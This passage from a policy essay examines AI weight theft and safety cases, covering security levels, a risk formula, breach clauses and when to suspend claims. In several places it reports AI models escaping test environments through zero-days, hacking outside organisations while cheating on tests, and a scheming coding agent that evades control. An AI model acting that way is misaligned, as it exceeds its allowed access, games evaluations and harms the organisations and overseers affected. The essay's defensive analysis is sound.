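and the chance of another theft in the following year rises to about 37% if nothing changes. These numbers are invented as well, but a developer that reuses its old estimate after a theft is ignoring the most informative test its security has ever had.

In practice, developers would usually change something after a theft. Banerjee notes that thieves might get only one chance, because developers would tighten their security in response, although he would not be surprised if they got many. One of Braun's readers hoped that AI systems would do much of the work of improving security, and linked to Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*. Among other strategies, it describes applying control techniques to humans by having an AI system watch what employees do and flag suspicious actions for review, in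 some cases before they take effect. Redwood Research does not regard its arguments as airtight, and a developer whose weights had just been stolen would need to show that such a system works before relying on it.

### The whole-model claim

The whole-model claim also covers the thief's copy, where the control measures and the model's refusal training give it little support. The remaining evidence is about what the model is able to do, so the claim fails unless the stolen copy can do little harm.

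That sounds like an inability argument, and a developer that could make one would hardly have needed a control argument. The exception is a model that is dangerous because of where it is deployed rather than because of its general ability. The coding agent can corrupt a successor's training data or sabotage safety research only because it works on the developer's systems, and a copy on a thief's servers has no such access. If the developer needed control measures only for these risks, it could still argue that a copy outside the company is fairly harmless. It would have to test the model without its refusal training and allow for improvements that a thief might make through retraining or better supporting software.

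This option isn't available for a more capable model. A model that could help someone build a weapon or break into critical computer systems can, once stolen, do so from any data centre, and the developer should then withdraw the whole-model claim.

Braun also worries that research on control may encourage companies to develop and use models that can cause significant harm if the control measures fail or somebody steals the model. Greenblatt correctly replies that other safety strategies have the same drawback, but control still has it. If the developer would not have built the coding agent without a control safety case, it accepted the risk of theft when it relied on that case, and the case should state that risk.

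### How the damage fades

A stolen model benefits the thief only to the extent that it improves on what they could have had anyway, so most of the advantage disappears once a comparable open-weight model is released. Clymer and colleagues' definition of a catastrophe has the same consequence, because it excludes catastrophes that would have been likely anyway. The release may not make the world any safer, but the theft then accounts for less of the danger.

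The most recent estimate of the delay is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla reported a gap of around 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla based this on how long humans take to do the tasks that models can complete half the time.

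Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in hacking than they do on average, and the hacking gap matters more here. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index of cyber abilities kept by the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

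The earlier a model is stolen, the longer the thief's advantage lasts. If a thief takes a leading model on the day of its release, comparable open-weight models should follow in about three months on Raschka's estimate, or in six to seven months for hacking. A theft four months after release gives the thief no general advantage and two or three months' advantage in hacking. A theft four months before release gives the thief about seven months in general and ten or eleven in hacking. Developers therefore have good reason to treat an unreleased model as more sensitive than the one their customers use.

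None of these figures is a safe basis for a promise. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, the 4.4-month gap would close in about eleven months, which few people would expect. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn that every benchmark is a product of its era and that comparing all models on a single set of benchmarks is a mistake. A developer would do better to check whether open-weight models have matched its own model in the abilities that its safety case treats as dangerous.

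Some of the damage doesn't fade this way. A thief who used a stolen model to speed up their own AI research keeps the results after the model has become ordinary. The release of a comparable open-weight model also doesn't restore the developer's deployment claim, because the thief can keep studying the deployed weights for as long as the developer runs them. And if the coding agent is scheming, as the control argument assumes, an open-weight model with the same abilities might not have the same goals. So the arrival of open-weight models mainly reduces the harm that people can do by misusing the stolen copy.

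### Who has the copy

A stolen model spreads least when a state keeps it to itself. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish one, because the original developer could easily recognise its own model and exposure of the theft would harm them diplomatically. They might sell it to another state, perhaps for more than $100 million, although he doubts it would be worth much to a buyer. But a state can do a great deal with a single copy, such as carry out mass surveillance, develop weapons or speed up AI research. A state also threatens the deployment claim more than any other holder, because it has the staff and computing power to practise against the developer's oversight. Banerjee also thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the developer's other secrets.

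One of Braun's readers thought that states would probably apply strong control and avoid misuse, and another thought the opposite. A third expected thieves to take the safety methods along with the model, because they would not want to lose control of it either, and recommended publishing those methods and the code. Publishing them conflicts with keeping the details of oversight secret. The developer could publish its general methods and withhold the specifics of its own monitoring, but a thief unwilling to accept the overhead of running control measures will not use either. Braun did not want to rely much on thieves acting responsibly, and Greenblatt agreed that some of them might not see that control was in their own interest.

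Criminal groups have fewer resources, and hardware is probably their main obstacle. The weights of Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the frontier, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up that Mozilla lists for running it needs at least 64 specialised chips, as Tom's Hardware reports. A stolen frontier model is likely to have similar requirements. A group without such hardware gains little until it rents some or finds a buyer for the weights. A group that has the hardware could also run the best open-weight models, so the stolen model gives it an advantage for months rather than years. That advantage lasts longest in hacking, which is presumably what the group wants the model for. The developer can't expect such a group to guard the weights well, and the group may resell them or let them leak.

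Banerjee considers theft by activists who want to publish the weights very unlikely, but weights can also leak by accident. After a public leak, nobody can contain the model, and the developer can no longer see how people use it. CBS News describes how Anthropic found accounts using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned and reported them, and used the findings to improve its safeguards. It could do this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees, whereas nobody can ban users from a model whose weights have leaked.

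Some effects of a leak can reduce its harm. Defenders get the model too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safeguards on leading closed models blocked some of Hugging Face's investigation, so it used open-weight models instead. Independent researchers can also study the leaked model and report weaknesses in its oversight, whereas a state that stole the weights would keep those weaknesses secret. And many people who download the weights won't be able to run them. But the whole-model claim still fails if the model can help with, say, biological weapons, where a single capable user may be enough to cause the harm.

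The remaining possibility is that the thief loses control of the model. To be consistent, the developer has to take this seriously, because its control argument assumes that the coding agent is looking for a way to cause a catastrophe. A copy of the same weights would do the same, probably under weaker restrictions. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, report that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from internal tests and hacked companies. If two of the leading developers could not contain their models during tests, a criminal group or a hurried government programme may well do worse. Once the model is acting on its own, the thief's caution, diplomatic interests and shortage of money no longer limit the harm.

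Stolen weights can pass from one kind of holder to another, as when a state sells its copy or a criminal group lets its copy leak. The developer often will not know who has the weights, so it should judge each claim by assuming the worst holder it cannot rule out.

| Who holds the copy | Deployment claim | Containment claim | Whole-model claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state that guards it | Weakened; the state can practise at length and may have the documentation | False for the first copy; further spread is still preventable | Fails if the model helps with weapons, surveillance or AI research |
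| A criminal group | Weakened; practice is limited by hardware and skill | False for the first copy; resale or a leak may follow | Fails if the model helps with serious crime, especially until open-weight models catch up |
| Anyone, after a public leak | Weakened; anyone with the hardware can practise, but researchers may report what they find | Lost for this model; still matters for the monitor and later models | Fails unless the model can do little harm or equally capable open-weight models already exist |
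| Nobody, because the thief has lost control | Weakened; the outside copy may act against the developer on its own account | Lost unless somebody finds and shuts down every escaped copy | Fails unless the model can do little harm even when it acts freely |

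## Choosing the security level the case requires

A developer can rule out some of these holders by showing that its security would stop them from taking the weights. RAND's scale helps because it grades security by which attackers it can stop. The developer names the strongest attacker who would want the model and finds the level that stops that attacker. In the safety case, it then states the gap between that level and the one it has reached.

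### Who would want the model

An attacker's interest in a model's weights depends on how much the weights offer beyond what the attacker could get without stealing them. The table shows one reasonable way to match models to attackers, but this is a judgement, and a reviewer may want to move a model down a row.

| What the stolen weights would add | Strongest attacker likely to want them | Level the case requires |
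|---|---|---|
| Little, because open-weight models are about as capable | Opportunists who take whatever they find | SL2 |
| A few months' lead in hacking or fraud | Criminal groups, and employees who could sell to them | SL3 |
| Substantial help with espionage, surveillance or weapons | State-sponsored groups that have many other targets | SL4 |
| A large speed-up of AI research, or a decisive military advantage | The most capable states, as a top priority | SL5 |

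The coding agent belongs in the last row if it speeds up AI research as much as its developer hopes.

Requiring SL5 for every model would make every safety case fail for the same reason, and reviewers could not use the cases to tell a dangerous model from a fairly ordinary one. Some state could probably steal any model it wanted badly enough, but a state that will be able to download a similar model in three months has little reason to use one of its best operations to steal this one. A developer that relies on this argument should write it down so that a reviewer can dispute it.

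The hardest choice is between SL4 and SL5, because it depends on the priorities of foreign governments. The developer can't observe these, though its own government may know something about them. *AI Security Priorities*, based on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts in the field, recommends that governments share classified threat intelligence with AI companies. Without such intelligence, a developer has no good grounds for choosing SL4 for a model that could change the pace of AI research.

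Motives can also change during the year the safety case covers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes the legitimate routes to its models' abilities. Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to use a model without safeguards, so theft becomes more attractive. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report fits this expectation. The malicious cyber operations that Anthropic (2026) described between December 2025 and August 2026 all used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, whose safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. A criminal who wants those two models' abilities without the safeguards has to steal the weights or wait for an open-weight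 equivalent.

Attackers are becoming more skilled too. When Anthropic put nation-states out of scope in April, its example of their capabilities was "novel zero-day attack chains". A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. In July, two of OpenAI's own models used zero-days when they escaped from their test environment. According to OpenAI, they exploited one in a proxy for software packages, then gained further privileges and moved through the research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. In one of their attacks on Hugging Face, they combined stolen credentials with more zero-days. Although the models were cheating on a test rather than stealing weights, the incident shows that states are no longer the only ones with this skill. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking, so criminal groups may well have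 comparable tools by early 2027. The developer should therefore match attackers to levels by what they can do, even if this means treating a well-equipped gang as a state-sponsored group.

### What developers say they have reached

Anthropic applies its current protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons. In April, Anthropic described the weight protections as a defence against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. ai.rud.is reports that in August they still did not cover attacks by nation-states or sophisticated insiders.

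The exclusion of sophisticated insiders covers more people than the term suggests. Anthropic defines them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or "can request time-limited access" to such systems. Skill is not part of the definition, so an ordinary engineer who can request an hour's access counts as sophisticated. The protections therefore cover only the insiders with the least opportunity to steal the weights. Before the change that Greenblatt criticised in May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

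ASL-3 covers most of the outside attackers in RAND's SL3 but leaves out some of the insiders, so a reviewer who needs SL3 should not accept ASL-3 as its equivalent.

Anthropic lists the same ten main controls in both reports. Several of them make stolen credentials less useful: employees need hardware keys to log in, only approved devices can reach systems that hold weights, privileged cloud sessions expire after an hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved locations. A second employee has to approve access to the weights. Other controls restrict which software can run on staff devices and where anyone can store weights. Others separate the more sensitive networks from the rest and search the logs for anomalies.

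The remaining control limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, which works because weights are so large. Copying the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take about 43 hours at a hypothetical limit of 10 megabytes per second, or about 18 days at 1 megabyte per second. The limit gives the developer time to notice a transfer, so its value depends on someone monitoring outgoing data.

An outsider can't judge how well these controls work. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten in August without saying which six. The redaction is a sensible precaution against attackers, but a reviewer without access to the full report has to rely on Anthropic's summary of which attackers it can stop.

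The comparison is less direct for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic says both companies adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months of its announcement. But a framework sets out the protections a developer intends to require, not which attackers it can stop today. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report states that no frontier AI developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the bar of stopping sophisticated insiders and nation-states with novel zero-day chains.

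The statement is plausible, although Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' security and looks better if they all fall short too. RAND thought in 2024 that no one could reach SL5, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that AI companies face nation-state threats "that exceed what any single company can address alone". A reviewer of an OpenAI or Google DeepMind safety case should therefore ask the developer which attackers it has evidence it can stop, and assume that a leading state could take the weights unless the answer shows otherwise. The escape in July doesn't prove that OpenAI's weight security falls short, because a company may protect its weights better than its test environments.

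A developer's security level is also no higher than that of the least secure place where it keeps a copy of the weights. A company may protect its own servers well but send the weights to a cloud provider with poor security. According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists this among the reasons security is getting harder, because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security is unevenly developed. The coding agent's weights are on servers that its developer runs, which makes the developer's level easier to check, but backups and test copies also count.

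### Stating the gap

Suppose that the coding agent's developer has the same protections as Anthropic. The case requires SL5, and the developer has evidence for most of SL3. It could state the gap like this:

> We have evidence that our security stops most criminal groups, corporate spies and employees who cannot request access to the weights. We have no such evidence for employees who can request access or for intelligence services. We believe at least one intelligence service would make stealing this model's weights a top priority.

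This statement is more useful than "our security falls two levels short" because readers can see from it who might steal the model, and that hiring more guards against criminals would not close the gap.

The statement covers only human attackers, so the developer still needs its separate argument about self-exfiltration. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that it occasionally gave Mythos Preview relatively sensitive internal access, which increased the risk of exposing sensitive data.

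### How soon the gap could close

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has dated goals, which give some idea of the pace. Two of its projects, which Anthropic calls "moonshots", bear directly on the assumption that the weights are secure.

In an update of 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices. It had also looked at the systems that would take longest to adapt to air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. Most of the work was running workloads in prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity. Anthropic did not focus on building matching physical security. It has started to put some of the necessary controls into production, and it plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

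In May, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when powerful AI may arrive. It completed the first phase partly to reach a firmer view. In its October update, Anthropic reported progress but didn't withdraw its doubt. A prototype without matching physical security is still some way from a network that could keep out an intelligence service. A safety case for the coming year shouldn't rely on isolation that the developer hasn't built.

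The other project is inference verification, which checks that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic's prototype runs on live traffic. While developing it, the company began to sign all of its internal token traffic cryptographically, which has already revealed one rare and harmless fault. Inference verification supports the condition that nobody has altered the weights, since it could show that the model in use is the one the red team tested. It does nothing to prevent copying, because a thief would run the copy elsewhere.

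The roadmap's more conventional goals include comprehensive central records of Anthropic's critical AI development by 1 January 2027. AI systems would search these records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI, which could eventually help with the insiders Anthropic now excludes. By 1 July 2027, Anthropic aims to have made a strong majority of the security improvements on a long list. In October it added physical data centre security to this goal because it is building more of its own data centres.

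In the same document, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, which is uncomfortably close to these dates. It expects to have met most of its goals by early 2027, but the broad security improvements may come months later. A model with those capabilities belongs in the last row of the table above, so the required security level could rise before the achieved level does. Anthropic adds that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", since attackers adapt. For the coding agent's developer, this means a level measured at the start of the year may not hold at the end.

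Some of the gap is beyond any developer's control. The experts behind *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national deterrence strategy as the most important priority of all, ahead of any technical measure. Deterrence would make states less willing to steal weights, without making the theft harder. The list also includes confidential computing, which protects weights in hardware while the model runs, and a tamper-proof hardware module to hold them. These are proposals for research and development, so a developer can't cite them as protections it has. (Some of the contributors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and could profit from several of the recommendations, as the paper discloses.)

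### The record of known thefts

A developer could estimate its risk from past weight thefts if they were common and public, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed cases as of December 2025. Two incidents since then have come close enough to weight theft to be worth examining.

In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, ai.rud.is reports. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had accessed any weights. Because the contractors did not have a copy of the model, Anthropic could end their access by closing the route.

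The second incident did involve weights. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. According to 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026), the company first reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. A month later, it said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 specifies that the intruders had accessed incomplete model weights, while the Russian business magazine Инк simply lists model weights among the compromised data.

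Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the intruders belonged to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. On 24 October, attackers got into Fireworks again through an outside cloud provider that hosted its development machines. The damage also spread to customers. Инк reports that an attacker obtained an access key that the coding company Cursor had given to Fireworks, and later used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension.

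This was unauthorised access to weights, and possibly theft, but not of a leading model. The models were unfinished and belonged to customers of a company that mainly serves open-weight models, so many of them were probably adaptations of models anyone could download. The incident is little evidence of whether a state could steal weights from Anthropic or OpenAI. It does show that criminals now reach places where companies keep weights, and that a company's first account of a breach can be wrong about whether they did.

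### Pricing the assumption

A level on RAND's scale describes attackers, whereas the coding agent's developer has promised a number: at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe within a year. To connect the two, it needs four estimates:

- p, the chance that somebody steals the weights during the year
- c, the chance that control fails and the developer's own copies cause a catastrophe, if nobody steals the weights
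- c′, the same chance if somebody does steal them
- h, the chance that the stolen copy causes a catastrophe

The total risk is then

(1 − p)c + p[1 − (1 − c′)(1 − h)].

The first term is the risk in a year without a theft. The square brackets contain the risk in a year with one, when a catastrophe can come from the developer's copies, the thief's, or both. The formula treats these two dangers as independent.

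Take c = 0.1%, p = 5%, c′ = 1% and h = 10%. All four figures are illustrative. The value of c is the limit that the developer has promised. The value of c′ would follow, for instance, from a 9% chance that the thief makes a rehearsed attack on the developer's copies and the 11% chance of success calculated earlier for such an attack. The bracket comes to

1 − (0.99 × 0.90) = 10.9%,

and the total to

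(95% × 0.1%) + (5% × 10.9%) = 0.095% + 0.545% = 0.64%.

That is more than six times the promised limit, and theft accounts for about 85% of it. The developer can use the formula to see where further effort would help most. Halving c through better control measures would lower the total only to 0.59%, while halving p through better security would lower it to 0.37%. Even if control eliminated all risk in years without theft, the possibility of theft would still leave a risk of about 0.55%.

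The theft term exceeds the other term once p passes about 0.9%. Above this point, most of the risk comes from years in which somebody steals the weights, so a safety case that discusses only control measures mostly addresses the smaller part of it. Even if c is zero, the developer can promise a total below 0.1% for the whole model only if p is below about 0.92%. If c is 0.1%, any chance of theft pushes the total above 0.1%.

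The developer should state the formula's simplifications. The formula counts only one theft and assumes it happens on the first day of the year, which overstates the risk from a theft in November. But the stolen copy remains dangerous after the year ends, so if h covers only harm within the year, the developer leaves out most of the damage from a late theft. It would be better to estimate h over a longer period and say so. The calculation should also include self-exfiltration. The control measures are supposed to prevent it, so the developer can include it in c, provided that c also covers what an escaped copy might do.

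### How little anyone knows about p and h

The chance of theft depends on who tries and how often they succeed. An invented breakdown shows where the 5% might come from.

| Attacker | Chance of a serious attempt in a year | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Employees who can request access | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| The most capable states | 10% | 40% | 4% |

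Together these give a chance of about 5%. A developer can fairly describe its security programme as not covering some attackers, but those attackers still belong in the risk estimate. If a developer whose security covers only criminal groups counted only the first row, p would be 0.5% and the total risk 0.15%, about a quarter of the figure for all attackers.

Reaching the required level doesn't guarantee a low enough p either, because a level means only that the attacker will probably fail. Suppose the developer improves its security until it stops the most capable states 80% of the time, which would be a remarkable achievement. Their chance of success falls from 40% to 20%, and p falls to about 3%, but the total risk is still 0.42%, more than four times the promised 0.1%.

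The public record can't settle the matter. Suppose five leading developers had each gone three years without a theft, for a total of 15 company-years. If the true chance of theft were 18% a year, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the record would rule out only rates above about 18% with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that p is below 0.9% would take about 330 company-years without a theft. These figures assume that every theft becomes public. If only half did, the 15 company-years without a known theft would be compatible with a rate of up to 36%. For thefts by leading states, the share that becomes public may be much lower than half, given what RAND's interviewees said about such attacks.

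Past years are also a poor guide because the models are becoming more valuable and the attackers more capable. A developer can't conclude from the absence of known thefts that p is below 1%. None of this proves that p is high, and a developer could argue that it is low because its weights are better protected than most or because no state has shown much interest so far.

There is no clean record from which to estimate h, because nobody has observed what a thief does with a stolen frontier model. The value depends on who takes the model and how soon equally capable open-weight models appear. It could be well under 1% for a model that open-weight models soon match, or far above 10% for one that helps with biological weapons and leaks to the public.

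The developer can at least show how much the answer depends on its guesses. With c held at 0.1% and c′ at 1%, the total risk varies as follows.

| | h = 1% | h = 10% | h = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1% | 0.12% | 0.21% | 0.41% |
| p = 5% | 0.19% | 0.64% | 1.63% |
| p = 20% | 0.48% | 2.26% | 6.22% |

The highest figure is about fifty times the lowest, although a reviewer could defend each of the six values of p and h.

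Every figure in the table is above the promised 0.1%. The developer should report the range, because readers will mistake the middle figure for a measurement if it appears alone.

### When the gap stays open

The coding agent's developer can't reach SL5 this year. It has four options for dealing with the shortfall, and it can combine them.

It can narrow the claim. Instead of promising that the model will not cause a catastrophe, it promises this only for the copies it runs. The risk covered by that deployment claim is

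(1 − p)c + pc′ = 0.095% + 0.05% = 0.145%,

which is much less than 0.64% but still above the limit. To promise 0.1%, the developer would have to add the condition that nobody steals the weights. Narrowing the claim makes the safety case more honest without making anyone safer. The risk from the thief's copy is still there, and whoever approves the deployment should see an estimate of it next to the claim.

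Limiting the model does reduce the risk. The developer can keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people request access, which lowers p. It can also lower h by leaving out abilities that the agent doesn't need. A coding agent has little use for detailed knowledge of dangerous biology, for example, although it would be hard to remove its hacking ability without making it worse at programming. Halving h in the example lowers the total to 0.39%, almost as much of a reduction as halving p.

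Limits on who may use the model don't have this effect. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only and sells Fable 5 more widely with stronger safeguards. But according to ai.rud.is, the two have identical weights, so a thief who takes either one has both.

A model's weights exist as soon as training ends, so postponing deployment leaves them as exposed as before unless the developer also takes them off its networks. It can even make a theft worse for a time, because a thief who takes an unreleased model has a longer lead over everyone else. Postponing training avoids this and gives the developer time to improve its security, but competitors may not wait. Anthropic plans to publish policy options for the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or to explain why it decided not to, which suggests that it doesn't think each company can settle the pace alone.

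Finally, the developer can write the safety case as if the theft had already happened. It sets p to 100%, so the risk for its own copies becomes c′, which is 1% in the example. It then has to improve its control measures until they keep c′ at 0.1% against a red team that has the weights and knows how the oversight works. This may require giving the agent fewer permissions. If the developer succeeds, the deployment claim no longer depends on p, which is the hardest number to measure.

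The whole-model claim gains very little from this work. With c′ at 0.1% and the other figures unchanged, the total risk is still about 0.60%, because nearly all of it comes from what the thief might do with the stolen copy.

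## Recognising a breach and suspending the safety case

If somebody steals the coding agent's weights, the safety case will still contain the old figures, and employees may go on citing them until someone decides that they no longer hold. A breach clause is the part of a safety case that settles this in advance. It lists the security events that suspend the case and what the developer must then do. Suspending a claim means that the developer may not use it to justify running the model until there is new evidence for it, though the claim may still turn out to be true.

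The developer should write the clause before it deploys the agent, because people will disagree once suspending the safety case means giving something up. Senior employees at Anthropic argued on both sides before the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The clause should also name the person who declares a breach. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary rulebook for developers of general-purpose AI, has a sensible model for this, in which the executive who monitors risk is not also in charge of research or product development.

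### Defining a breach

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025), of Apollo Research, proposes that American law require a "national security case" before a company releases a frontier model to the public. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in that case, a definition that suits a breach clause well. The company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The first notice could be brief, covering what happened, the effects and the company's response. The agency could then coordinate containment, investigate the cause and require all relevant companies to improve their security.

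Other dangerous industries have similar deadlines. American nuclear plants must report incidents within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories must report an organism's escape from containment within 24 hours. They also report events that harmed nobody. In 2024, a nuclear utility notified its regulator because a secondary containment facility had stopped working for eight hours, although there was no sign that the reactor would melt down.

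Ortega compares this definition with the OECD's, which defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" harms such as deaths or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The staff on duty may lack the expertise to judge what is plausible, but they can compare an event with a written list of claims. This is a considerable advantage after a theft, because anyone can see that the containment claim has failed, even though nobody can say within a day what an unknown thief will do with the weights.

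Ortega acknowledges several gaps in the proposal. It doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim, or how companies should discover incidents. It covers only publicly deployed systems, so the coding agent, which works inside the company, would be exempt. It also gives companies a reason to make few claims, since they then have less to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and require some broad claims.

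A breach clause should use the wider of Ortega's wordings, which covers any event that "weakens the evidence for a claim or argument chain", because a theft removes much of the evidence for a deployment claim even if the claim remains true. Under the narrower wording, a developer could act on the incentive to claim little by making only a deployment claim, then argue that a stolen copy weakens nothing it has said about its own copies.

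### Five kinds of event

Taken literally, the wider wording would suspend the safety case over every minor finding, so the clause has to grade events by severity. The deadlines in this table are suggestions and run from when the developer learns of the event.

| Event | Effect on the safety case | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed theft | The containment claim is false; the deployment and whole-model claims are suspended | Immediately |
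| Suspected theft | All three claims are suspended unless the developer finds an innocent explanation | 24 hours |
| Unexplained gap in the logs | Same as suspected theft if a copy could have left during the gap | 3 days |
| Newly found weakness, no sign of use | The claims stand if past use would have left traces and there are none | 1 week |
| Outside event that weakens a defence | The developer re-examines every claim that relies on the defence | 2 weeks, or less if attackers already know how to exploit it |

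A theft is confirmed if, for example, the weights appear online or a seller proves they have a copy. But the developer shouldn't wait for proof that a complete copy has left its systems. The European Commission code counts both the unauthorised transfer of weights and unauthorised access to them in their secure storage as exfiltration.

Developers will probably suspect most thefts before they can confirm them. Fireworks AI initially reported no sign of access to its customers' models and corrected this a month later, so an early report from the developer's own investigators that they have found no sign of theft should not be enough to lift a suspension.

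A developer with a gap in its logs can't use them to show that no theft took place during that time, though the gap isn't itself evidence of theft. Anthropic had an eleven-month gap in logs other than its records of access to weights. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters against biological weapons misuse and the logging of suspicious traffic on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, and a model it used to screen them flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. A developer can therefore fill a gap afterwards if it has a second record. But Anthropic also concluded that it was now more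 likely to have other problems of this kind that it hadn't found, so a breach clause should require a search for them.

Without a second record, the developer has to consider how long the gap lasted. If outgoing data is limited to 10 megabytes per second, at most 12 gigabytes can leave in 20 minutes, which is less than 1% of a model the size of Kimi K3. The developer can disregard such a gap if it knows that the limit stayed in force. It should still add up the gaps over the year, since a thief could take part of the file during each one.

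A developer might discover that a storage server accepted expired credentials for six months, but find no trace of an intrusion. If the logs cover all six months and would show any intrusion, the developer can fix the flaw and keep its safety case. Otherwise the lack of traces is only weak evidence that nothing was stolen, and the developer should treat the weakness as a suspected theft.

The last kind of event happens outside the company. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the American standards institute, are not affected. But both companies brought forward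 their move to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027 and tightened security around their most capable models.

The coding agent's developer should reopen its safety case even though nobody has broken into its systems. Cryptography may protect the stored weights, the connections they travel over, employees' logins and the fingerprint that shows whether anyone has altered the file. The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so the developer can't check whether it uses them, but it can find out which of its systems already follow the new standards and treat the others as doubtful. OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding their methods, but they point out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Better encryption also can't protect past transfers. Anyone who recorded the encrypted weights in transit may be able to decrypt them later.

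Outside events can be more ordinary than this, such as a data theft at one company that weakens a defence at another. In April 2026, members of a private Discord chat reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

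### How much suspicion is enough

The developer can derive the standard of evidence that Ortega leaves open from its own risk limit. Let q be the probability that somebody has stolen the weights, given everything the developer knows. The risk from its own copies is then

(1 − q)c + qc′,

where c and c′ are, as before, the risks without and with a theft. In the earlier example, c alone used up the 0.1% limit. Suppose that better control measures have reduced c to 0.05%, while c′ is still 1%. The risk then exceeds 0.1% once q exceeds 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%.

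The developer should therefore suspend the deployment claim while a theft is still quite unlikely. If it waited until theft was more likely than not, the risk from its own copies would already exceed 0.5%, five times the limit.

But a single alarm usually leaves the probability of theft well below 5%. Suppose the system that monitors outgoing data would raise an alarm in 90% of thefts and raises ten false alarms a year. If the chance of theft is 5% a year, the developer can expect 0.045 real alarms a year, so any particular alarm has about a 0.45% chance of being real. To reach 5%, the developer needs further evidence that is about twelve times as likely after a theft as without one. An unexplained login to the same server might be enough.

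This makes it tempting to dismiss alarms without much thought. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It has since begun to tighten the criteria for dismissing a warning. A breach clause could require anyone who dismisses an alarm to explain why in writing, and a second person to check the explanation.

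### Theft that nobody notices

All of these triggers depend on somebody noticing a problem, so if a theft goes undetected, the clause has no effect and the safety case stays in force. Two episodes at Anthropic in 2026, neither involving stolen weights, show how long a security failure can go unnoticed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began looking for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations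 it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions.

That search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it about seven months later, in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic already had the evidence, but nobody had examined it with the right question in mind. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

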